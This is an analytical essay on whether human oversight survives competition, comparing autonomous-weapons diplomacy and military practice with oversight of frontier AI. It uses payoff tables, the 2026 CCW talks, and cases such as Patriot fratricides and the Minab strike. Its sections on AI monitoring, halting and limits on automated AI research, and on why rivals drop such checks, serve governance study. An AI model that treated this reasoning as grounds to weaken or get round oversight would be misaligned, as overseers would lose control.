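# What Autonomous Weapons Teach About Keeping Human Oversight of Advanced AI Under Competition

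## What is being compared, and why might rivals drop human oversight?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Since 2013 governments have argued over whether to ban such weapons, restrict them, or leave them to the existing laws of war, while some of the same governments have been building them. AI companies now face a similar question about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Testing a system, watching it and waiting for a person's approval all take time, and a company or country that keeps these checks may fall behind one that does not. The weapons dispute is older, so it offers some evidence on whether human oversight lasts when rivals have a reason to drop it.

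### Human control over weapons

The United States has had a policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes its central definition of an autonomous weapon: a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this definition depends on what the human does, not on the machine's physical form. A common example is the anti-radar loitering munition, which hovers over an area and homes in on radar signals. The person who launches it chooses the place and time, but its sensor determines which radar it hits. Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* also counts landmines as autonomous weapons, including a sheet-iron one from the American Civil War, because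 a mine has a sensor, a way of reacting to it and a charge.

When a human is in the loop, a person must approve each action. A drone pilot who picks out a vehicle on a screen and fires a missile at it is in the loop, even if the missile then steers itself. US policy calls such weapons semi-autonomous. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft not pick its own targets if it lost contact with its operator.

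With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a gun on US warships that tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while the crew supervises. The same older directive let commanders use supervised weapons like this to defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but never to select humans as targets. These weapons still count as autonomous weapons under the US definition, because the operator can override them but does not choose their targets.

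Meaningful human control is a proposed standard under which people must understand, direct and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. A July 2015 open letter used the phrase in calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control, and more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the time The Conversation published *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. An ordinary artillery strike comes close to meeting the standard. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Kyle Bogosian describes one from his own service in a field artillery unit. An observer requests fire on a position, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and only then do the gun crews shoot. People know roughly what the shells will do, choose where they land, and can call a halt. Bogosian argues, however, that nobody in this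 chain sits down to deliberate about the killing, so a machine taking over part of it would remove less than critics suppose.

The definitions are still changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the US directive. A bill in the US Congress would cover weapons that "identify, select, or engage" targets unaided. Because of the "or", it could also cover systems that find targets but leave the shooting to a person.

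### Oversight of frontier AI

An oversight requirement is a rule that people must test, approve, monitor or be able to halt an AI system. For frontier AI, oversight starts before release, when a company tests whether a new model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and whether it behaves as its makers intended. Many models now work as agents, which take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. A company can keep a human in the loop by requiring a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, such as deleting files or spending money. Monitoring is closer to having a human on the loop, since people, usually with the help of other software, review what the system has been doing and step in if something looks wrong. Monitoring only helps if those people can also shut down a running system or stop the training of a new one.

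Outside evaluators, who don't share the company's stake in the result, repeat some of the tests. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with employee-like access. The last kind of oversight limits automated AI research, which means using AI systems to build better AI systems. A company might cap the share of its research that AI may lead, or require a person to review AI-written changes before they go into the next model.

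The competitive worry is most acute for this last limit. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

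### Why each rival might drop its checks

The two rivals, A and B, could be armies, companies or countries. Each either keeps human oversight or drops it. The numbers show how well each rival does, with A's listed first, and higher is better. They are made up, and only their order matters for a single choice.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
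| **A drops oversight** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one rival drops human oversight, it gets 4 because it moves faster than the other, which is still waiting for approvals and gets 1. If both drop it, neither is ahead and both have the less controlled technology, so each gets 2.

If B keeps oversight, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping oversight whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both drop it and each gets 2, when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Brookings describes the arms-control debate as a contest between two fears, and both appear in the table. Advocates of treaties fear the spread of terrible weapons (the 2, 2 outcome), and opponents fear an adversary who builds what they have given up (the payoff of 1).

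Now suppose the other numbers stay the same, but a rival that drops oversight alone gets 2.5 instead of 4 because it harms itself. Its weapon might fire on its own troops, or its AI system might do damage that nobody catches in time.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A drops oversight** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps oversight, A now prefers to keep it too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B drops it, A still prefers to drop it, since 2 is more than 1. Two outcomes are therefore stable, and which one the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will keep oversight with probability *p*, keeping it is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and dropping it is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A does better by keeping it when *p* is above two-thirds. In the first table, dropping oversight is better by exactly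 1 whatever *p* is, so no amount of trust would make A prefer to keep it.

Much depends on whether careless rivals hurt themselves, and people disagree about that. Bogosian thought armies would police this themselves, because a military has little use for a machine that makes serious errors much more often than its soldiers do. A commenter under the post answered that algorithms tend to work well until they suddenly don't, and gave the example of 2010, when automated trading helped send the stock market down around 10 per cent within minutes before it recovered. The commenter therefore wanted a person to approve every decision to kill. If the commenter is right, the harm is real but rare, and because each side acts on what it thinks it gains, a rival can go a long time choosing as if it were in the first game when it is really in the second.

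Both tables also cover only one round, but real rivals meet again. Suppose the situation in the first table repeats, with a nine-in-ten chance of another round after each one. If both keep oversight throughout, each can expect a total of 30. If A drops it, and B sees this at once and drops for good from the next round on, A gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 22, so dropping no longer benefits A. If A can hide the drop for six rounds, its expected total is about 29.4, still slightly less than 30, but if it can hide it for seven, the total rises to about 30.4. The same two rivals may therefore keep oversight or drop it, depending on what dropping gains, whether the other side can see it, and how the other side responds.

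### Where the comparison came from

The worry that a race would make AI more dangerous predates the comparison with weapons. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, argued that governments had a decent chance of building general AI first, and that hostility between them could lead to more risk-taking and worse judgment. He added that people should perhaps not publicise this too openly, in case doing so sped up the race.

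Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, tied the two subjects together in November 2020. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, was writing for readers of two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom cared a great deal about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) and rather less about drones. He called the governance of autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI," and gave seven parallels:

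- A race is both natural and dangerous in each case.
- Militaries may become involved in AGI and are certain to be involved in weapons.
- National governments are likely to be involved in AGI and certain to be involved in weapons.
- Secrecy, and information that is dangerous to spread, are likely in both.
- Both raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility, perhaps more openly with weapons.
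- Unpredictability and loss of control are central to both.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later versions because they are competent.

Aguirre also described how competition could wear down control without anyone deciding to give it up. An army wants its own weapons to be predictable. But once they fight other autonomous weapons, the enemy can exploit that predictability, so designers have a reason to make them less predictable and faster. He expected weapons that react to each other unpredictably and too quickly for people to step in.

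Aguirre argued that, tactically, weapons offered "the easiest possible opportunity for a 'win' in coordination amongst military powers." AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in such weapons, few manufacturers were yet making money from the kinds a treaty might ban, and a European poll had found 73 per cent in favour of a prohibition. Aguirre noted that a campaign group had commissioned the poll, and he thought public understanding was fairly low. He also argued that the institutions needed to govern AGI were very unlikely to appear quickly or from nowhere. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that writes economic standards, had begun work on AI, but they left out military matters to make agreement easier.

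### The early objections

In the comments under Aguirre's post on LessWrong, a reader whom others addressed as Ben saw at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that case. Aguirre conceded that the weapons work would then be less relevant, and said it made sense to plan for several scenarios. Events have mostly supported Ben on this point, since employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although they were asking the US government to support an international effort. Some later scholars share a version of his doubt about treaties. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and proposes new models such as an "AI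 cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

A second worry was that some states would not sign an agreement. In Rohin Shah's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), an issue of his newsletter on AI alignment, a contributor named Nicholas summarized Aguirre's post. He liked the idea of a trial run but thought that an agreement might weaken the states that joined without slowing those that stayed out (this is the 1 in the first table). He added that nuclear weapons had been hard to contain even though they are far more complex and visible to develop than autonomous weapons. Shah thought the post had moved the debate forward but remained uncertain. Aguirre had tried to answer this objection in a footnote, where he wrote that no serious person was proposing to disarm alone and that the whole point of a multilateral treaty is that it binds everyone. That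 answers the charge of naivety but leaves open what happens when a state refuses to join, or joins and cheats.

Ben and another commenter, Oliver, were more worried about a treaty that was adopted but worked badly. Ben thought "human in the loop" rules were too weak to do much, because someone in an office could press "confirm" every time without understanding the trade-offs the system was making. Oliver argued that governments can only write simple rules, which often make things worse, and that people who push through a bad rule on weapons will find it harder to win trust for a rule on AI, so a failed dry run would be worse than none. Aguirre replied that agreements tend to make further agreements easier, and that the right comparison was with treaties such as the ban on biological weapons, which he considered almost entirely good. Neither side had much evidence about whether such efforts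 use up trust or build it.

kbog (2019), in *On AI weapons*, rejected the premise that the weapons were bad, concluding that they might bring more benefits than risks and that the neglected question was who would control them in a domestic power struggle. Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, took the dangers seriously but advised donors to work with key states on confidence-building measures rather than on multilateral treaties.

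The most damaging objection to the idea of an easy win came from a critic, apparently Bogosian again, on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post. He allowed that AI weapons looked like a relatively easy area for military coordination, but said that would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility." He had already written that arms control seems to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security. He suggested starting with civilian AI or supercomputing, which would be easier. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone cared enough about those areas to want a treaty, and that the point was to reach agreement on something that matters to militaries.

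The two positions are in tension. Aguirre himself wanted to begin with small anti-personnel drones partly because they gave major powers little advantage. But a ban that is easy because the weapon has little use is a weak precedent for AGI, which would be useful for almost everything. Banning a useful weapon would set a more valuable precedent, but it would not be easy.

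## Has the rule that humans control weapons survived competition?

In 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. No treaty required a person to control each use of force then, and none does now. Most people expected a person to be in control, and competition could weaken that expectation without any government breaking a law. Whether the rule has survived therefore has different answers for international law, for the orders governments give their own forces, and for the battlefield.

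### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW has 128 member states and regulates each kind of weapon through its own protocol. It has five protocols so far, and campaigners wanted a sixth. Members decide by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that any single country can therefore block an agreement, and that any deal is likely to be limited to what every member will accept.

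Diplomats began meeting informally on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 its members agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply in full to autonomous weapons, so an attacker must tell combatants from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. They also affirm that people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, because nobody can hand accountability to a machine. According to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, the United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since. Russia also bases its position on them.

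That was possible because responsibility requires less than control does. A commander who sends a weapon to search an area for six hours is responsible for whatever it hits, even if nobody can call it back. Meaningful human control would also require someone to be able to call it back.

States that wanted this stronger rule repeatedly failed to get it. A review conference in 2021 ended without a decision to negotiate. In 2023 fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a protocol that would ban weapons unable to comply with the laws of war and put the others under strict human oversight. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) notes that this went further than the whole membership would accept. Members instead told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty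 or a list of advice, so states that disagreed about whether to have a treaty could work on the same text.

A large majority of states wanted the treaty, though its size depends on the question. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the November 2026 conference. If all 98 are CCW members, that is about three in four. In September 2025, 42 states by the campaign's count, or 39 by the Lieber Institute's, had jointly called for negotiations on the experts' draft. The largest count is the 156 states that backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. But that resolution, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes it, only urged CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

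The experts finished on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. That day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft most states supported. It also cited diplomats who said Washington had formally approached at least six countries to back its position. The group still adopted a report by consensus. The following week its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and said they required control and human judgment over the weapons, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, that important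 paragraphs were gone, and that another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia held it up on the first day by objecting to the agenda. Russia had already sought limits on the campaign groups that attend as observers. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate complained of "accusatory, politicized statements against States Parties" and wanted observers to keep to their own specialities, as the United Nations' transcript shows. Once work began, the United States proposed a five-year window to discuss non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within one year.

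Before the meeting seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording of the mandate through the week:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
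| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

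Changing "protocol" to "instrument" removed the promise that the result would be law. By 2:00 the majority had given up that promise and was trying to keep a commitment to negotiate and a mention of prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and the head of its delegation was said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The final text lets states work on a possible accord until 2028, but they must do so "by consensus", so any member can block whatever they write.

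Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the last sessions were closed, so parts of his account rely on what delegates told him or said in the corridors. ABC News and NPR both confirm the outcome. In his title he blames Russia and the United States equally, but in his account of the last night, Russia is the country that refuses to move. The American objections came earlier, in the September deletions and the five-year proposal. It is hard to know whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 text, because Russia's refusal meant it never had to.

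Consensus gave the objectors an advantage that had little to do with their numbers, because they could accept having no treaty if the talks collapsed. The majority had to offer concessions to avoid leaving with nothing, and kept offering them until 3:30 in the morning. There is still a case for working by consensus in the CCW, because it keeps the armies that build most autonomous weapons in the talks. A treaty without them would restrain mostly states that pose little danger. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to negotiate elsewhere, which would mean a treaty without the major powers.

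### The reasons the objectors gave

The United States has opposed a treaty under more than one administration. In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating. According to the outlet, officials feared that a treaty would impede legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in countries that complied, and would not address the dangers of faulty algorithms outside autonomous weapons. They preferred non-binding principles for all military AI.

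American delegates have since repeated three arguments, which the Lieber Institute sets out. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, in telling civilians from combatants, weighing proportionality and taking precautions. The second is that commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon stay accountable for it throughout its life. The third is that a fixed standard of control would make forces less effective against adversaries who face no such constraint. This third argument describes the situation with the payoff of 1 in the first table. As a case against a treaty, it depends on an unstated belief that the adversary would not join or would cheat.

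In public, Russia argues against new rules without mentioning rivals. Its delegate said in September 2026 that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI and that Moscow saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". The delegate said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods. Russia also expects the weapons to reduce harm. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the advantages Russia claims: more precision, better combination of sensor data, and no fatigue or stress.

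A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened under competition over the six months to September. The United States had refused a binding treaty long before then, but in 2026 it also changed what wording it would accept in a nonbinding text. At the March session its delegation refused the term "human control" altogether and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The wording matters in practice because an engineer can test whether a person is able to stop a weapon but cannot test for good faith.

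### What governments require of their own forces

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification, realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials must approve most weapons that choose their own targets before development begins and again before fielding. Supervised defensive weapons like the Phalanx are exempt from this approval process, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

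The directive bans no category of weapon and does not require anyone to approve each target. American delegates stress that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A system that shoots down drones in a dangerous area may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition over a crowded city. The Lieber Institute's essay interprets the policy more strictly, saying that AI should never replace the informed human judgment required before someone authorises force. That is correct if authorising force can mean launching the weapon, but the directive requires less than this if it means choosing the specific person or vehicle to attack, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets after the operator's last action. A commander can exercise the required judgment hours earlier, when choosing the place, the time and the kind of target.

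The rule is also only a department's policy, which the secretary of defense can rewrite, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update. The same month, a Senate committee produced text that would write the human-judgment standard into law, which would make it harder to change. The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which suggests that the standard will have to cover many more weapons. In its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons that went beyond "any lawful use".

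Russia also has written guidelines, in a 2022 concept for its armed forces' use of AI weapons. At the talks it lists reasonable measures, including fail-safes, limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack, training for operators, and the technical means to intervene or switch a weapon off. A commander can satisfy them by planning the mission and keeping the power to abort, without approving each attack. But Russia treats all of these measures as an internal matter, so no other state could say that it had broken the rule.

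China sounds like the strictest of the three. It says that weapons must always remain under human control and that it supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after everyone has agreed on definitions and scope. Then there is its definition of the weapons it would ban. In a 2022 working paper China gave five traits:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so that nobody can intervene.
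- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that people do not control.

The ban covers only weapons that have all five traits, so a weapon that its crew can switch off falls outside it, however badly the weapon tells soldiers from farmers. The fourth trait is being indiscriminate, which the laws of war already forbid, so China would be giving up only weapons that no state may lawfully use. It would regulate the rest by requiring "appropriate" human involvement, a term as vague in China's proposal as it is in US policy. The Lieber Institute thinks this is closer to having a person on the loop than to requiring human approval of each attack.

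### What weapons do in the field

The Phalanx and anti-radar munitions have selected their own targets for decades, but they attack missiles and radars, and few people have objected to them. The dispute is about weapons that select people, or vehicles with people inside, and there is little public evidence about those.

Critics most often cite a case from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, and that its users had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any particular strike happened in that mode, or that such a strike killed anyone. The boldest claim from Ukraine came from Saker, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, which told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had found and attacked targets without human help, on a small scale. Saker has a commercial interest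 in saying this, and footage of a strike seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target.

More recent reporting is cautious. In November 2026, ABC News reported activists' claim that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few instances, but added that they had not been widely deployed. NPR reported that in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, people were still in control, "albeit very remotely", of drones that were killing civilians.

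Weapons that can finish an attack alone after a person has begun it have certainly spread in Ukraine. Both armies jam each other's radio links, so pilots often lose contact with their drones just before impact. With machine vision, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails. Under the American definition this is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. But once the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if a child walks into view or the software locks on to the wrong vehicle. The rule that a person chooses the target has survived here, but the pilot has lost the power to stop the attack, which is part of what meaningful human control would require.

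Jamming has pushed armies towards machine vision, but also towards designs that keep a pilot in control. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, so the pilot keeps live control and can abort until the end. This gives some support to the view that armies will keep people involved when a person adds something the software cannot yet supply. It is little guide to what they will do when the software improves or when one pilot has to manage fifty drones. Dropping the human step also saves time, and the pressure to do so is stronger where targets move fast.

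Drone pilots with full control of their weapons have not spared civilians. The Lieber Institute cites UN figures for 2025 of 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine, up 120 per cent on the year before, and describes Russian crews deliberately hunting civilians, a practice people have called a "human safari". It treats this as evidence against Russia's claim that AI weapons improve compliance with the law. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because people chose the victims and the software was not at fault. The attacks do damage Russia's credibility as a judge of its own controls, and they count against the view that having a human in the loop is a protection in itself.

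The war in Gaza shows how a person can remain in the loop but do very little. Early in the war, the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender, which, according to the Lieber Institute, marked tens of thousands of people as possible targets. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, even though the system had an error rate of around 10 per cent. At those rates, an operator reviewing 1,000 people would have about five and a half hours to find about 100 mistakes. These details come largely from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to *+972 Magazine*, and the Israeli military disputed their account. If the officers were right, the approval step remained but no longer served most of its purpose, and no rule then under discussion in Geneva would have been easy to enforce against the army.

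### Nuclear launch decisions

Rivals did agree in one narrow area. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it, so the new element was China's agreement.

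The commitment is about a sentence long and covers only the decision to launch. It does not cover AI that might interpret radar data beforehand or recommend a response to a president with ten minutes to decide, so a leader could formally make the decision while relying on a machine for everything that informs it. The commitment does not define control or provide for inspections, and it does not include Russia. Because it is not a treaty, either government could abandon it without breaking a law.

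The agreement was probably easy to reach because neither side wanted what it gave up. A machine that can start a nuclear war by mistake endangers its owner, so the second table above describes the two countries' situation: a rival that drops oversight alone harms itself. But an automatic response might deter an enemy who hoped to kill the leadership first. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that reason, though by most accounts a duty crew still had to take the last step.

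### What is left of the rule

The requirement that a human answer for an attack has held best. The United States, Russia and China all affirm it, but it restricts them little, because a commander can answer for a weapon that nobody supervises. People also still choose the target in most known drone strikes. It is difficult to credit the rule with that, since the software may not be good enough yet, and the rule will not be tested until it is.

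In practice, human control of weapons has weakened. Machine vision has removed the chance to call off some attacks, the time taken for human approval in Gaza seems to have shrunk to seconds, and the United States, which accepted broad language about human responsibility in 2019, would not accept the words "human control" in 2026. Competition explains some of this. The United States explicitly cites the fear of adversaries without constraints, and jamming is a direct result of the war in Ukraine. But Russia would probably object to outsiders defining its duties even without a race.

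States have never created a binding duty to keep a person in control of each attack or agreed on a definition of control, and no major power has promised to give up a useful autonomous weapon. Competition therefore had no such rule to destroy, but it helped stop states from creating one, even though a majority were in favour and they had thirteen years to do it.

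## How much speed does a rival gain by removing human checks?

In the first table above, a rival that was the only one to drop oversight scored 4 instead of 3, but only the order of those numbers mattered. The real gain depends on how long the human step takes compared with the work around it. Ten seconds of human thought takes up most of the time a ship has to stop a missile, but makes no difference to a raid that officers have planned for a week. Ten hours of human review can be a tenth of one AI research project and most of another.

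### Seconds and radio links

Suppose a missile is flying low towards a ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. If the ship's radar first detects it 5 kilometres away, the crew has about 17 seconds before it hits. If an officer takes 10 seconds to look at the screen, rule out a friendly aircraft and give the order, the missile is then 2 kilometres away and the crew has about 7 seconds left.

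Suppose the ship's interceptors fly at 600 metres a second and the ship can launch another as soon as one misses. If a computer fires at once, the first interceptor meets the missile 3.3 kilometres out, the next at 2.2 and the next at 1.5. If the ship waits those 10 seconds for the officer, the first meeting comes at 1.3 kilometres. Suppose too that the wreckage still strikes the ship if the interception is closer than 1 kilometre. The ship then gets three tries if the computer fires at once, but only one if it waits for the officer. If each try has an even chance of success, the ship stops the missile 87.5 per cent of the time without waiting and 50 per cent of the time if it waits.

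The value of saving the officer's 10 seconds falls quickly as the warning time grows. A ship that sees the same missile 50 kilometres away has 167 seconds, and the officer uses about 6 per cent of that time. The saving matters more when missiles arrive together, because an officer who needs 10 seconds for each cannot deal with five in 17 seconds. Crews can also decide in advance, switching a gun to automatic when they expect an attack and switching it back afterwards, so a person still chooses when the gun may fire by itself.

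Jamming is a separate reason to remove the person. A small attack drone flying at 28 metres a second (about 100 kilometres an hour) that loses its radio link 300 metres from a vehicle has roughly 11 seconds left to fly. Without a pilot or software to steer it, the drone can only hold its course, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second will have travelled more than 100 metres by the time the drone arrives. The army must then either let software finish the attack or waste the drone.

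Software that follows a target the pilot has already marked solves most of this problem, so an army gains much less by also letting the drone pick the target. Letting the drone pick still helps where jamming covers the whole approach, because the pilot never sees the area and cannot mark a target there. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and software-run attacks, depending on the mission. An army with such a weapon could have a person authorise attacks wherever the link holds.

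Speed matters far less when the target is a building. A cruise missile needs about an hour to cover 900 kilometres, and staff may have put the building on a list weeks earlier. Spending half an hour checking that the building still matches its listing hardly delays a single strike. In a large campaign, though, checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of analysts' time. A commander who wants to hit them all in the first few days needs either many analysts or shorter checks.

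### What the speed has cost

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot defends troops against missiles and aircraft, and it can run almost automatically. On 23 March one battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the operators, who had about a minute, accepted this. On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the computers had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The operators got an order to make their launchers ready, and no one realised that in automatic mode the system would then fire by itself.

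The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. The batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. At those numbers, a system that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a threat would raise about four false alarms for every nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

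It's not obvious that the speed was worth having in these two cases. Patriot batteries need it against ballistic missiles, which leave crews little time to deliberate. But Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so it could not have launched radar-homing missiles at a Patriot from the air, and a slower check on that category would have done very little harm. The Tornado case is also awkward for supporters of human control, because people were in the loop, but they had a minute to decide and their screen misidentified the aircraft.

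Newer software adds failures that are harder to foresee. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and they warn that commanders who trust the model too much may not notice. A slow check gives someone a chance to catch the error only if that person has another source of information.

Fast weapons on both sides also create the risk of what Scharre calls a "flash war", after the 2010 stock-market crash described earlier. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but nobody has the authority to halt two armies' programs. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagined two swarms of armed drones close to each other in a crisis. Each side's software reacts to the other's within seconds, and nobody can test the two together beforehand because neither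 army will give its software to the enemy. The shooting could start because one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. Each side also has a reason to fire first, since a swarm that waits may be destroyed.

Horowitz (2019), in *When Speed Kills*, agreed that leaders who fear losing at machine speed will want faster weapons, but he gave more weight to commanders' reasons for restraint. They want weapons that follow their orders, and they fear accidents. Nobody has seen a flash war, so the argument rests on analogy with markets and on smaller cases. In one that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe, a border robot mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

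If the argument is right, it changes the game in the first table, where both rivals get 2 when both drop oversight. If an accidental war were likely enough, that 2 would fall below the 1 that a rival gets for keeping oversight when the other drops it. Each rival would then do better to keep oversight if it expected the other to drop it, but each would also be tempted to drop its own and count on the other to be careful.

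The worst recent case was a cruise missile strike, a kind of strike in which seconds matter least. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the toll at 175 or more. Turse reported that by March the Pentagon had found that the missile was American and attributed the strike to a "targeting error".

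Accounts differ on AI's part in the error. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite a *Military Times* investigation that traced it to the Maven Smart System, an AI platform that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Maven's old data still listed the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than a decade. Wan and colleagues argue that people working at Maven's pace deferred to it. Bloomberg later reported that officials involved in an internal Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays that report under a headline that goes further than the officials did.

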